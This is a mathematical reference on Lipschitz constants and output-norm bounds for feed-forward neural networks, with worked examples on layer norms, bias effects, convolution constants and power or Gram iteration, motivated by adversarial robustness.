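# Lipschitz and norm bounds on neural networks over bounded inputs, with fixed linear maps, and their use in robustness analysis

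## Norms, balls and Lipschitz constants of deep networks

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the distance between two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. If L is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century mathematician who used a condition of this kind to show when a differential equation has only one solution. For a neural network, it measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. It became important because trained networks are far more sensitive than their accuracy suggests.

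Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled correctly. For each photograph they ran an optimiser to look for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The changes were nearly invisible. On a scale where a pixel value runs from 0 to 1, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, and AlexNet's answer for the altered pictures was "ostrich". Random noise does much less damage. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the pictures hard for a person to read, yet a small network still got 51% of them right; changes of about 0.06, chosen against that network, brought its accuracy to 0%. Such inputs go by the name of adversarial examples. (Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*,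 credit Battista Biggio and coworkers with finding the same weakness independently. Biggio is also an author of that tutorial.)

Szegedy and colleagues also analysed a network as a chain of layers, each of which can enlarge the difference between the original and altered inputs by at most some factor. The whole network can then enlarge it by at most the product of those factors. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) write in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that this was, to their knowledge, the first upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. For AlexNet's first layer, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound of 2.75. They noted in their 2013 paper that a small enough upper bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

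Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255.

### Norms and balls

That last figure depends on a choice of how to measure the size of a change. A norm ‖x‖ assigns a length to each vector x. Only the zero vector has length zero, doubling a vector doubles its length, and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. This reference needs the following norms of a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ):

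- the ℓ1 norm, ‖x‖₁ = |x₁| + … + |xₙ|;
- the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm, ‖x‖₂ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²);
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖x‖∞ = the largest of the |xᵢ|.

The vector (3, −4) has length 7 in the ℓ₁ norm, 5 in the ℓ₂ (Euclidean) norm and 4 in the ℓ∞ norm. Without a subscript, ‖x‖ is the Euclidean norm.

The ball of radius R around the origin is the set of all x with ‖x‖ ≤ R. In the plane, it is a disc for ℓ2, a square with sides parallel to the axes for ℓ∞, and a square with corners on the axes for ℓ1. Real data often lies in such a ball. For example, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so its ℓ2 norm is at most √3072 ≈ 55.4, and the ℓ2 ball of that radius contains every possible image in this format.

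The choice of norm hardly matters in two dimensions, but it matters a great deal in 3,072. There, a change of 8/255 in every coordinate has ℓ∞ length 0.031, ℓ2 length 1.74 and ℓ1 length 96. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this to explain adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear score w·x has n weights of average magnitude m, moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight raises the score by εmn. The ℓ∞ length of the change is ε however large n is, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to n. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a step of 0.007 per coordinate was enough to change the answer. That step is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after the network rescales the pixels.

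### How far a matrix can stretch a vector

The operator norm of a matrix A is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, which is the maximum of ‖Ax‖ / ‖x‖ over all nonzero x. It depends on the norms used for the input and the output. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) lists the standard formulas for the case where both norms are the same. In absolute values, the ℓ1 operator norm is the largest column sum and the ℓ∞ operator norm is the largest row sum. The ℓ2 operator norm, also called the spectral norm, is the largest singular value, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA.

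The matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has columns with absolute sums 7 and 5, so its ℓ1 norm is 7. Its rows have absolute sums 3 and 9, so its ℓ∞ norm is 9. For the spectral norm, AᵀA has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), with eigenvalues 45 and 5, so ‖A‖₂ = √45 ≈ 6.71. An operator norm is the largest stretch over all directions, and most directions are stretched less. The vector (1, 1) attains the spectral norm because A sends it to (3, 9), and √90 / √2 = √45. The vector (1, −1) goes to (3, −1), a stretch of only √5 ≈ 2.24.

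The three values are close here because the matrix is small. For a matrix with n columns, the ℓ∞ norm can be up to √n times the spectral norm, and √n is about 55 for a layer that takes a CIFAR-10 image as input. A bound in one norm may therefore give little information about an attack measured in another.

### The network

A feed-forward network of depth D alternates affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) with a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, which acts on each coordinate separately:

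h₀ = x

h_k = σ(W_k h_{k−1} + b_k) for k = 1, …, D − 1

f(x) = W_D h_{D−1} + b_D

The matrices W_k are the weights and the vectors b_k are the biases; training adjusts both. The norm of layer k is s_k = ‖W_k‖. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image classifiers, also fits this form because a convolution is multiplication by a matrix in which the same few weights appear many times.

Each affine map has Lipschitz constant exactly s_k, because the bias cancels and the outputs for two inputs x and y differ by W_k(x − y). Biases do affect the value at the origin, f(0), and hence the size of the output. The most common activation, ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), has Lipschitz constant 1, as does tanh. Published constants for other activations are not always reliable. Scaman and Virmaux give 1 for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in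 Deep Learning* that the exact value is 1/4. The value 1 is still a valid upper bound for the sigmoid. The constant for GELU is about 1.13, so a calculation that assumed 1 would produce a false bound.

For a classifier, f(x) is a list of scores, one per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The predicted class jumps at a boundary, so, as Brau and colleagues note, a classifier that predicts more than one class is not Lipschitz in the strict sense. The term "Lipschitz classifier" means that the scores are Lipschitz.

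### Global and local constants

The global Lipschitz constant of f is

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs x ≠ y,

where sup means the least upper bound. The local constant Lip(f; R) is the same quantity with x and y both in the ball of radius R around the origin. Fewer pairs compete, so Lip(f; R) ≤ Lip(f), and the two can be far apart. The function f(x) = 10·max(0, x − 1) is a network of depth 2 with one hidden unit. On the ball of radius 1 it is zero throughout, and Lip(f; 1) = 0. For every larger R the constant is 10.

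Papers on robustness often use "local" for a small ball around one data point instead. The definition is the same apart from the centre, but the Lipschitz constants can be very different, because a network may be flat near its data and steep elsewhere.

### The constant as the largest Jacobian norm

Comparing all pairs of points is awkward, and derivatives offer a way round it. The Jacobian J(x) of f at x is the matrix of its partial derivatives; for a very small step v, f(x + v) is close to f(x) + J(x)v. On an open convex set, a Lipschitz function satisfies

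Lip(f on the set) = sup ‖J(x)‖ over the points x of the set where J(x) exists.

The change in f from x to y is the integral of J(x + t(y − x))(y − x) for t from 0 to 1. Its norm is at most ‖y − x‖ times the largest Jacobian norm on the segment between them, so the Lipschitz constant is at most the supremum of ‖J(x)‖. The constant is also at least this supremum. At a point where ‖J(x)‖ is close to its supremum, a small enough step in the direction that J(x) stretches most makes the ratio of output change to input change arbitrarily close to ‖J(x)‖.

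Convexity keeps the straight line between any two points inside the set, and without it the formula can fail. For example, on a flat ring of inner radius 1 with a narrow wedge cut out, the angle travelled around the ring has a gradient no longer than 1, but its values at two nearby points on opposite sides of the gap differ by almost 2π. The function must also be Lipschitz. A step from 0 to 1 has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, but no finite Lipschitz constant.

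ReLU networks have kinks, where the Jacobian does not exist. Rademacher's theorem says that a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of zero volume, but a straight line could still run along a kink. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, deal with this through the generalised Jacobian, and for any choice of input and output norms. At a kink they take all limits of Jacobians from nearby smooth points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. An average of matrices cannot have a larger norm than the largest among them, and so, as *LipBaB* (2021), which presents a method for computing exact constants, also observes, one can leave the kinks out of the search. (Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for any open set, but their proof follows the segment between two points, so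 the set has to be convex.)

For ReLU itself the calculation takes one line. The derivative is 0 for t < 0 and 1 for t > 0, the generalised derivative at 0 is the whole interval [0, 1], and the largest value is 1. For a ReLU network the chain rule gives

J(x) = W_D G_{D−1} W_{D−1} ⋯ G₁ W₁,

where G_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer k whose input is positive and a 0 for each unit whose input is negative. As long as no unit switches, J does not change and the network is an affine map. So the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, and Lip(f; R) is the largest of the Jacobian norms among the regions that reach into the interior of the ball.

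Software can compute the wrong slope at a ReLU's kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), where σ is the ReLU. This function equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0 because it sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors arise only for a set of weights and biases of zero volume, so they are unlikely to occur in a trained network.

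### Bounded output, bounded slope, robust decision

A function with bounded output can still have an arbitrarily large slope. For example, sin(kx) stays between −1 and 1, but its Lipschitz constant is k. With k = 1000, the inputs −0.00157 and 0.00157 give approximately −1 and 1. Converting a classifier's scores into probabilities between 0 and 1 therefore doesn't protect it from adversarial examples, which can still move a probability from one end of that range to the other. Conversely, a bound on the slope and the function's value at one point together bound the output, but only on a bounded set such as a ball.

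A steep function can still give robust decisions. If the sign of 100x decides between two classes, the Lipschitz constant is 100, but at x = 5 no change smaller than 5 can alter the decision. The function 0.01x makes the same decisions with a Lipschitz constant of 0.01, and at x = 0.001 both are equally fragile. Robustness depends on the slope relative to the score's distance from the value where the decision flips. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives an extreme example, with two training points of different classes and a classifier that jumps halfway between them. The classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet each point can move by almost half the distance between them before its class changes.

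Liang and Huang prove a version of this for networks. If points of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, there are networks with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants that classify every point correctly under every change of size up to ε. These networks can be steep only in the gaps between the classes, where there is no data. The result does not guarantee that training will find such networks, but it means that a large global constant is not by itself evidence of fragility. The constant near the data is more informative. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) shows that for two classes some distance apart, there is always a function that has a small Lipschitz constant around every data point and is robust there.

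A small Lipschitz constant limits how quickly a classifier's score can rise away from the decision boundary, but it leaves the boundary's shape free. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that, under a mild technical condition, any two-class classifier's decisions can be reproduced by a function with Lipschitz constant 1, however intricate the boundary. A fragile classifier therefore has a 1-Lipschitz counterpart that is just as fragile, with scores close to zero at inputs where a small change can flip the decision.

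An upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, combined with the network's scores at one input, gives a robustness certificate, which is a distance within which no change to that input alters the predicted class. Learning theorists use the same constants and weight norms to derive generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data.

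## How large a network's output can be on a ball

There are two ways to bound the output of a network of depth D on a ball of radius R. The first adds up the most each layer can contribute, using only the layer norms s_k and the bias norms ‖b_k‖. The second combines a bound on the network's slope with its value at the origin, f(0), which takes one run of the network to compute.

### Adding up the layers

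Take an activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and σ(0) = 0, such as ReLU or tanh. Then |σ(t)| = |σ(t) − σ(0)| ≤ |t| for every number t, so applying σ to each coordinate of a vector cannot make the vector longer. Hence

‖h_k‖ ≤ ‖W_k h_{k−1} + b_k‖ ≤ s_k‖h_{k−1}‖ + ‖b_k‖.

The last layer has no activation and satisfies the same inequality. Since ‖h₀‖ = ‖x‖ ≤ R, substituting each layer into the next gives

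‖h₁‖ ≤ s₁R + ‖b₁‖

‖h₂‖ ≤ s₂s₁R + s₂‖b₁‖ + ‖b₂‖

and, after D layers,

‖f(x)‖ ≤ R·s₁s₂⋯s_D + the sum over k = 1, …, D of ‖b_k‖·s_{k+1}⋯s_D.

We call this bound the layerwise bound. For k = D, the product in the sum is empty and equals 1. Only the norms of the layers after layer k multiply its bias term, so when the norms exceed 1, the earliest biases are multiplied by the largest factors. *Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters* (Patil, Fallin and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version by induction on the layers.

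This bound is the best possible from the norms alone, because a ReLU network with one unit per layer, positive weights s_k and positive biases attains it at x = R.

### Starting from the value at the origin

For any x in the ball,

‖f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(0)‖ + ‖f(x) − f(0)‖ ≤ ‖f(0)‖ + Lip(f; R)·R.

Call this the origin bound. The exact value of Lip(f; R) is usually unknown, but the product bound s₁s₂⋯s_D, which the next section proves, can stand in for it:

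‖f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(0)‖ + R·s₁s₂⋯s_D.

In this form the origin bound is never worse than the layerwise bound. On a ball of radius zero, the layerwise bound shows that ‖f(0)‖ is at most the sum of the bias terms, and adding R·s₁s₂⋯s_D to both sides gives the claim. The origin bound can be smaller because it uses the actual value of f(0), where biases can cancel or be set to zero by ReLU, while the layerwise bound adds up their norms.

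A forward pass computes f(0) for one fixed network, but a proof about many networks needs a bound on ‖f(0)‖ that holds for all of them. *Robust Learning of Parsimonious Deep Neural Networks* (2022), for example, allows the weights to vary within limits and includes random variables in the network, so it adds a uniform bound on the output at zero to the Lipschitz term. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, also start from the origin bound, but they then replace ‖f(0)‖ with its layerwise estimate to get a constant that depends only on norms, which gives up the origin bound's advantage.

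### A three-layer example

Let D = 3, s_k = 2, ‖b_k‖ = 0.5 and R = 1. The layerwise bound is

1·2·2·2 + 0.5·(4 + 2 + 1) = 8 + 3.5 = 11.5.

If a forward pass gives ‖f(0)‖ = 0.3, the origin bound is 0.3 + 8 = 8.3.

One ReLU network with these numbers has two inputs, two units in each hidden layer and one output. W₁ and W₂ are twice the identity matrix, W₃ = (2, 0), b₁ = (−0.5, 0), b₂ = (0.4, −0.3) and b₃ = −0.5. At x = 0, the first hidden layer outputs ReLU(b₁) = (0, 0) and the second outputs ReLU(b₂) = (0.4, 0), so the network outputs 2·0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.

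The largest output of this network on the unit ball is 6.3, at x = (1, 0). The origin bound is higher, at 8.3, because it is calculated as if the output rose with slope 8 all the way from the centre to the edge. In fact, the network is flat until the first coordinate reaches 0.25, and only then rises with slope 8. Its Lipschitz constant on the ball is exactly 8, so a better estimate of the slope would not close the gap.

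The gain over the layerwise bound, 3.2 in this example, does not depend on R. On a ball of radius 55.4, which contains every CIFAR-10 image, the same norms would give a layerwise bound of about 446.9 and an improved bound of about 443.7. The slope term makes up almost all of both, so on large balls a better estimate of Lip(f; R) matters far more than the exact value of f(0).

### Growth with depth

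If every layer has norm s and every bias has norm β, the layerwise bound becomes

R·s^D + β·(s^D − 1)/(s − 1) for s ≠ 1, and R + Dβ for s = 1.

With R = 1 and β = 0.5, it takes these values:

| Layer norm s | D = 3 | D = 10 | D = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.73 | 2.34 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6 | 16 |
| 1.2 | 3.55 | 19.2 | 828 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 1,535.5 | 1.6 billion |

When s < 1, the bound approaches β/(1 − s) as D grows, and the radius of the ball soon has little effect. For s = 0.8, the limit is 2.5, and the input contributes only 0.001 at D = 30. When s = 1, the input's contribution stays at R, and each layer adds its own bias. When s > 1, both the input and bias terms grow like s^D, and for large D the biases have the same effect as increasing the radius from R to R + β/(s − 1).

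Activations with a bounded range limit this growth. Each coordinate of a tanh layer lies between −1 and 1, so a last hidden layer of n units has norm at most √n, and the output has norm at most s_D√n + ‖b_D‖ whatever the depth, the radius or the earlier weights. Patil and colleagues include this case in their lemma. With four units, s_D = 2 and ‖b_D‖ = 0.5, this bound is 4.5, which is smaller than both 11.5 and 8.3. With 1,024 units it is 64.5, which is too large to help at depth 3 but much smaller than 1,535.5 at depth 10.

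### What the biases change

The layerwise bound must include the bias norms. If W_D = 0 and b_D = C, the network outputs C everywhere, although the product of its weight norms is zero. *Understanding Weight Normalized Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2018) proves the stronger result that, even if the norm of each layer includes its bias, a network can equal any constant while the product of the norms is arbitrarily small. The last layer has the large bias, and tiny weights in the first layer reduce the product without affecting the output.

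One remedy is to append a 1 to the vector entering each layer and use the augmented matrix with rows (W_k, b_k) and (0, 1). The second row passes the 1 to the next layer, so each hidden layer's augmented matrix has norm at least 1 and cannot mask the effect of a later bias. The last layer needs only the row (W_D, b_D). *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) rewrites networks with biases using augmented matrices and constrains the product of their norms. It calls this product the network's Lipschitz constant, although in general it is only an upper bound on that constant. With the norms of the three-layer example, the augmented matrices can give a bound as high as 12.6, which is looser than the layerwise bound of 11.5.

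A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(αx) = αf(x) for every α ≥ 0, because max(0, αt) = α·max(0, t) and W(αx) = αWx for any matrix W. Its value at the origin is therefore zero, and its largest output on a ball of radius R is R times its largest output on the unit ball. Lip(f; R) is also the same for every R > 0, because the Jacobian does not change along a ray from the origin.

*Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) uses this property in image denoising networks. The paper removed the biases because ordinary denoisers overfitted to the noise levels in their training data, and the combined effect of their biases fluctuated wildly at other levels. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, checked the scaling on a trained network with 0.82 million parameters. The relative difference between f(αx) and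 αf(x) was exactly zero for α = 1/4, 1/2, 2, 4 and 8, where floating-point scaling is exact, and below 0.0001 for factors such as 1.3 and 3.7. A single unsuitable layer destroys the property. For example, LayerNorm, which divides a layer's values by their spread, cancels the factor α, and including it raised the relative difference to about 0.9.

Biases also matter less as the ball grows. For a ReLU network, f(tx)/t is the output at x of the same network with every bias divided by t, so it approaches the output of the bias-free network (the same network with its biases set to zero) as t increases. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses the corresponding fact that, far from the origin, the gradient of a network with biases resembles that of the bias-free network. The bias-free network's Lipschitz constant is therefore a lower bound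 for the original's global constant, but it can exceed the local constant. The earlier example, 10·max(0, x − 1), is flat on the ball of radius 1 but has slope 10 for positive x there once its bias is removed.

### Activations that are not zero at zero

The sigmoid has σ(0) = 1/2, and softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + eᵗ), has σ(0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Even a zero vector then leaves the activation with positive length. If the activation has Lipschitz constant c and layer k has n_k units, the hidden layers satisfy

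‖h_k‖ ≤ c·(s_k‖h_{k−1}‖ + ‖b_k‖) + |σ(0)|·√n_k.

The factor √n_k is the Euclidean length of a vector of n_k ones. In a sigmoid layer of 1,024 units, the extra term is 16. With c = 1/4 and the other values from the three-layer example, the layerwise bound is 49.4.

The origin bound has no width factor because f(0) already includes the effect of every σ(0). Its slope term is R·c^{D−1}·s₁s₂⋯s_D, which here is 8/16 = 0.5. Every output on the unit ball therefore lies within 0.5 of f(0), so if ‖f(0)‖ is 3, the output norm is at most 3.5.

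In the ℓ∞ norm, the vector of ones has length 1 and the extra term is |σ(0)|, but the bound can still depend on the width through the weights. Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2023), in *Neural networks*, bound each weight and bias by a number w rather than bounding the norms of matrices, so a row of W weights can add up to Ww. To cover the biases and σ(0) as well, they use |σ(t)| ≤ L(|t| + 1), where L is the larger of the activation's Lipschitz constant and |σ(0)|, which gives a growth factor of LW(w + 1) per layer. For a ReLU network of width 100 with entries up to 0.1, this factor is 110, whereas the row sums are at most 10. The looseness matters little in their theorem, which uses only the logarithm of the factor, up to a constant, but the bound would be useless as an estimate of a real network's output after a few layers.

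### Other centres and other norms

Nothing in the origin bound requires the ball to have its centre at the origin. On a ball of radius r around a point x₀,

‖f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x₀)‖ + r·(the Lipschitz constant of f on that ball).

Moving the centre of the ball can halve the slope term for images. All images in the CIFAR-10 format fit in a ball of radius 55.4 around the black image, or one of radius 27.7 around the uniform mid-grey image, in which every value is 0.5. Bapu and colleagues get the same effect by replacing the first bias b₁ with b₁ + W₁x₀, which moves the centre x₀ to the origin. They also cite Jung's theorem, by which any set in n dimensions fits in a ball whose radius is √(n/(2(n + 1))) times the largest distance between two of its points. In high dimensions, that factor is about 0.71.

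Moving the centre also allows the outputs to be bounded layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer lie within r of a known point and the layer's local Lipschitz constant on that ball is L, its outputs lie within Lr of that point's image. This ball of radius Lr is the input set for the next layer. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) uses this step to pass input bounds from layer to layer, and multiplies the layers' local constants to bound the whole network's local constant.

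Some proofs use Frobenius norms in place of spectral norms. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is at least as large as the spectral norm, so every bound above still holds with it, but it can be much larger. For example, the 100 × 100 identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10. Applying three such layers leaves every vector unchanged, but the product of their Frobenius norms is 1,000, while the product of their spectral norms is 1.

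Brahmbhatt, Saket and colleagues (2023), in *Label Differential Privacy via Aggregation*, append the biases to the weights and assume that each resulting matrix has Frobenius norm at most K, and that the input norm is at most K too. Their recursion is

‖h_k‖² ≤ K²(‖h_{k−1}‖² + 1),

and after D layers it gives an output of at most K·√((K^{2D+2} − 1)/(K² − 1)). For K = 2 and D = 3, that is 18.4. They require only that the activation be 1-Lipschitz, but the proof also uses ‖σ(v)‖ ≤ ‖v‖, which fails for softplus and needs σ(0) = 0.

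The layerwise bound is never worse than the squared recursion, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (s‖h‖ + ‖b‖)² ≤ (s² + ‖b‖²)(‖h‖² + 1). With the norms and radius of the three-layer example, the layerwise bound is 11.5, while the squared recursion gives at least 13.3, and more if the weight matrices have rank above one.

### A small output does not imply a small slope

A network of fixed size can be arbitrarily steep even when its outputs are small, although it has few units with which to produce oscillations like those of sin(kx). Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020) prove this in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*. For any Lipschitz activation that is not affine, they construct networks of one fixed architecture whose outputs shrink to zero everywhere while their Lipschitz constants go to infinity. Three units in the first hidden layer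 are enough.

With ReLU, the construction starts from

g(x) = σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1),

a triangular bump of height 1 between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. The network g(n²x)/n has height 1/n and slope n. For n = 1000, its output never exceeds 0.001, but its Lipschitz constant is 1000. The origin bound on the interval from −1 to 1 is just over 1000 even with the exact Lipschitz constant, a million times the largest output.

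Petersen and colleagues show that any weights that produce these functions with the same architecture must grow without limit as the functions get steeper, so a limit on the weights also limits the slope.

### What the bound is for

Many statistical arguments apply only to a loss with a known maximum. If a loss always lies between 0 and B, then by Hoeffding's inequality its average over N independent examples differs from its expected value by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nt²/B²). This holds for a network chosen without looking at those examples. For squared error, outputs of size up to M and labels of size up to Y give B = (M + Y)², so the number of examples needed for a given t and probability grows with the fourth power of M + Y. With labels up to 1 in the three-layer example, lowering M from 11.5 to 8.3 cuts that number by a factor of about 3.3.

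Brahmbhatt and colleagues use their output bound in this way to compare a network's average squared error on groups of people with its error on the individuals. For privacy, their data contain only weighted sums of labels over each group. One term in their failure probability falls exponentially in mθ²/B², where m is the number of groups and θ is the permitted difference. Because their bound on the output grows roughly like K^{D+1} when K exceeds 1, the number of groups the guarantee requires rises very quickly with depth.

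The output bound can also help compare two losses. The difference of two squared errors p² and q² is (p − q)(p + q). Bapu and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to limit p − q and the output bound to limit p + q. Their comparison of training and test error then contains a constant of at most 8(1 + ‖f(0)‖ + L)², where L is the Lipschitz constant. With ‖f(0)‖ = 0.3 and L = 8, this limit is about 692, and they note that the constant can be very large.

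Patil and colleagues write for control engineers who adjust a network's weights while it helps steer a machine, and who must prove that the whole system stays stable. These proofs often assume limits on how much the network's output changes when its weights change. The layerwise bound is the first step towards calculating those limits, because the effect of changing a weight depends on the size of the signal that the weight multiplies.

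## The product of layer norms as a bound on the Lipschitz constant

The product bound follows from the composition rule. If f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has Lipschitz constant L_g, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g·L_f·‖x − y‖,

so applying f and then g gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most L_g·L_f. A network of depth D is a chain of D affine maps with constants s₁, …, s_D and D − 1 activations with constant c. Using the rule at every link gives

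Lip(f) ≤ c^{D−1}·s₁s₂⋯s_D,

and for ReLU or tanh, where c = 1, this is the product of the layer norms. The proof works in any norm, as long as each layer's output norm is the next layer's input norm. The bound requires no data, ignores the biases and is the same for every ball radius R. It can be exact: the three-layer example in the previous section has layer norms 2, 2 and 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 8.

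### Constants of common layers

The Lipschitz constant of a dense layer is the operator norm of its weight matrix. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk et al., 2018) derives corresponding formulas for convolutions. A convolutional layer has a small filter F_ij for each output channel i and input channel j. Each channel is one image in the layer's input or output, such as the red part of a photograph. The layer slides F_ij over channel j and adds the results over all j. If the image wraps round at its edges, the matrix of one filter contains each filter coefficient exactly once in every row and column, so the absolute values in any row or column add up to ‖F_ij‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

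| Layer | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | largest column sum | largest singular value | largest row sum |
| Convolution | largest sum of ‖F_ij‖₁ over i, for any one j | largest singular value of the full matrix | largest sum of ‖F_ij‖₁ over j, for any one i |
| Max pooling, each input in at most m windows | at most m | at most √m | 1 |
| Residual block x + g(x) | at most 1 + Lip(g) | at most 1 + Lip(g) | at most 1 + Lip(g) |

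For example, suppose a layer turns a colour picture into a single channel using three filters, and the absolute values of each filter's weights sum to 2. The layer's Lipschitz constant is 6 in the ℓ∞ norm but 2 in the ℓ1 norm.

The spectral norm of a convolution has no such simple formula. Gouk and colleagues criticise earlier work for reshaping the filters into a matrix with one row per output channel and using that matrix's spectral norm instead. This can be much smaller than the true norm. A single 3 × 3 filter of ones becomes a row of nine ones, with norm 3, but the convolution multiplies a uniform image by 9. For filters of height h and width w, multiplying the reshaped norm by √(hw) gives an upper bound, which here is 3·3 = 9. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) describes a bound of this kind that takes the minimum over four ways of reshaping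 the filters, then derives a more accurate one.

Max pooling replaces each window of an image with its largest value. Gouk and colleagues give its constant as 1 in every norm, which is right when the windows do not overlap. But if 3 × 3 windows move two pixels at a time, one pixel can be the largest in four windows. Changing it then changes four outputs by the same amount, so the Euclidean constant is 2. Gouk and colleagues also give 1 for softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) proves that the exact value is 1/2.

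A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch g. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + Lip(g), by the triangle inequality and because the identity has constant 1. This bound is exact for g(x) = x, but for g(x) = −x it is still 2 even though the block always outputs zero. For fifty blocks whose branches have constant 1, the product of the bounds is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

Scaman and Virmaux combine the rules for sums and compositions in an algorithm called AutoLip, which works on any network built from operations with bounded derivatives. For each operation in order, AutoLip multiplies the Lipschitz bound on each input by the largest possible derivative with respect to that input, then adds the results. On a plain chain of layers, this gives the product bound.

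### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Computing all the singular values of a large layer is too slow, so most software estimates the largest one by power iteration. The method starts from a random vector v, replaces it with WᵀWv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v gradually turns toward the direction with the largest singular value. The estimate is ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. For a convolutional layer, Gouk and colleagues compute WᵀWv as a convolution followed by a transposed convolution, without writing out W.

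Power iteration estimates the spectral norm by how much the matrix stretches one particular vector, so the estimate can never exceed the true norm, and stopping early gives an underestimate. For the earlier example matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and spectral norm √45 ≈ 6.7082, starting from (1, 0) gives 5, then 6.672, then 6.7077. Starting from (1, −1) gives √5 ≈ 2.24 at every step, because that vector lies along the singular direction with the smaller singular value. A random start almost never lies exactly along such a direction, but it can be close enough to make convergence slow. Small errors also accumulate over the layers. If the estimates for 30 layers are each 1% too low, their product is 26% too low, and a robustness certificate based on it could be false.

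*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) gives a method that never underestimates the spectral norm. It replaces the matrix W with W\*W, where W\* is the transpose (with complex conjugates if W is complex), and repeats this on the result. Each step squares the singular values, so after t steps the largest is σ^{2^t}, where σ is the spectral norm of the original matrix. The Frobenius norm of the current matrix is at least that large, so its 2^t-th root is at least σ. For the same 2 × 2 matrix, this bound is 7.07 before the first step, 6.73 after one step and 6.7083 after two.

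The Frobenius norm of a matrix of rank r is at most √r times its spectral norm, and taking the root shrinks this factor quickly. For rank 1,000, the first estimate can be 31.6 times too large, but after ten steps the excess is at most 0.34%. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that the estimate is an upper bound at every step, for the Frobenius norm and for any other matrix norm in which the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large for a computer to represent, so the algorithm rescales the matrix at each step. It must undo the rescaling at the end, because otherwise the result might not be an upper bound. Each step multiplies two matrices, which takes more computation than a step of power iteration, but graphics processors do this quickly.

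### Why the product is loose

Even with exact layer norms, the product can be much larger than the network's Lipschitz constant. One reason is that the layers can stretch different directions. Let W₁ double the first coordinate and halve the second, and let W₂ do the reverse. Applying both leaves every vector unchanged, so the combined map has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product of the norms is 4. Scaman and Virmaux show that the product bound is exact only if each activation layer maps the most stretched output direction of one matrix to the direction that the next matrix stretches most.

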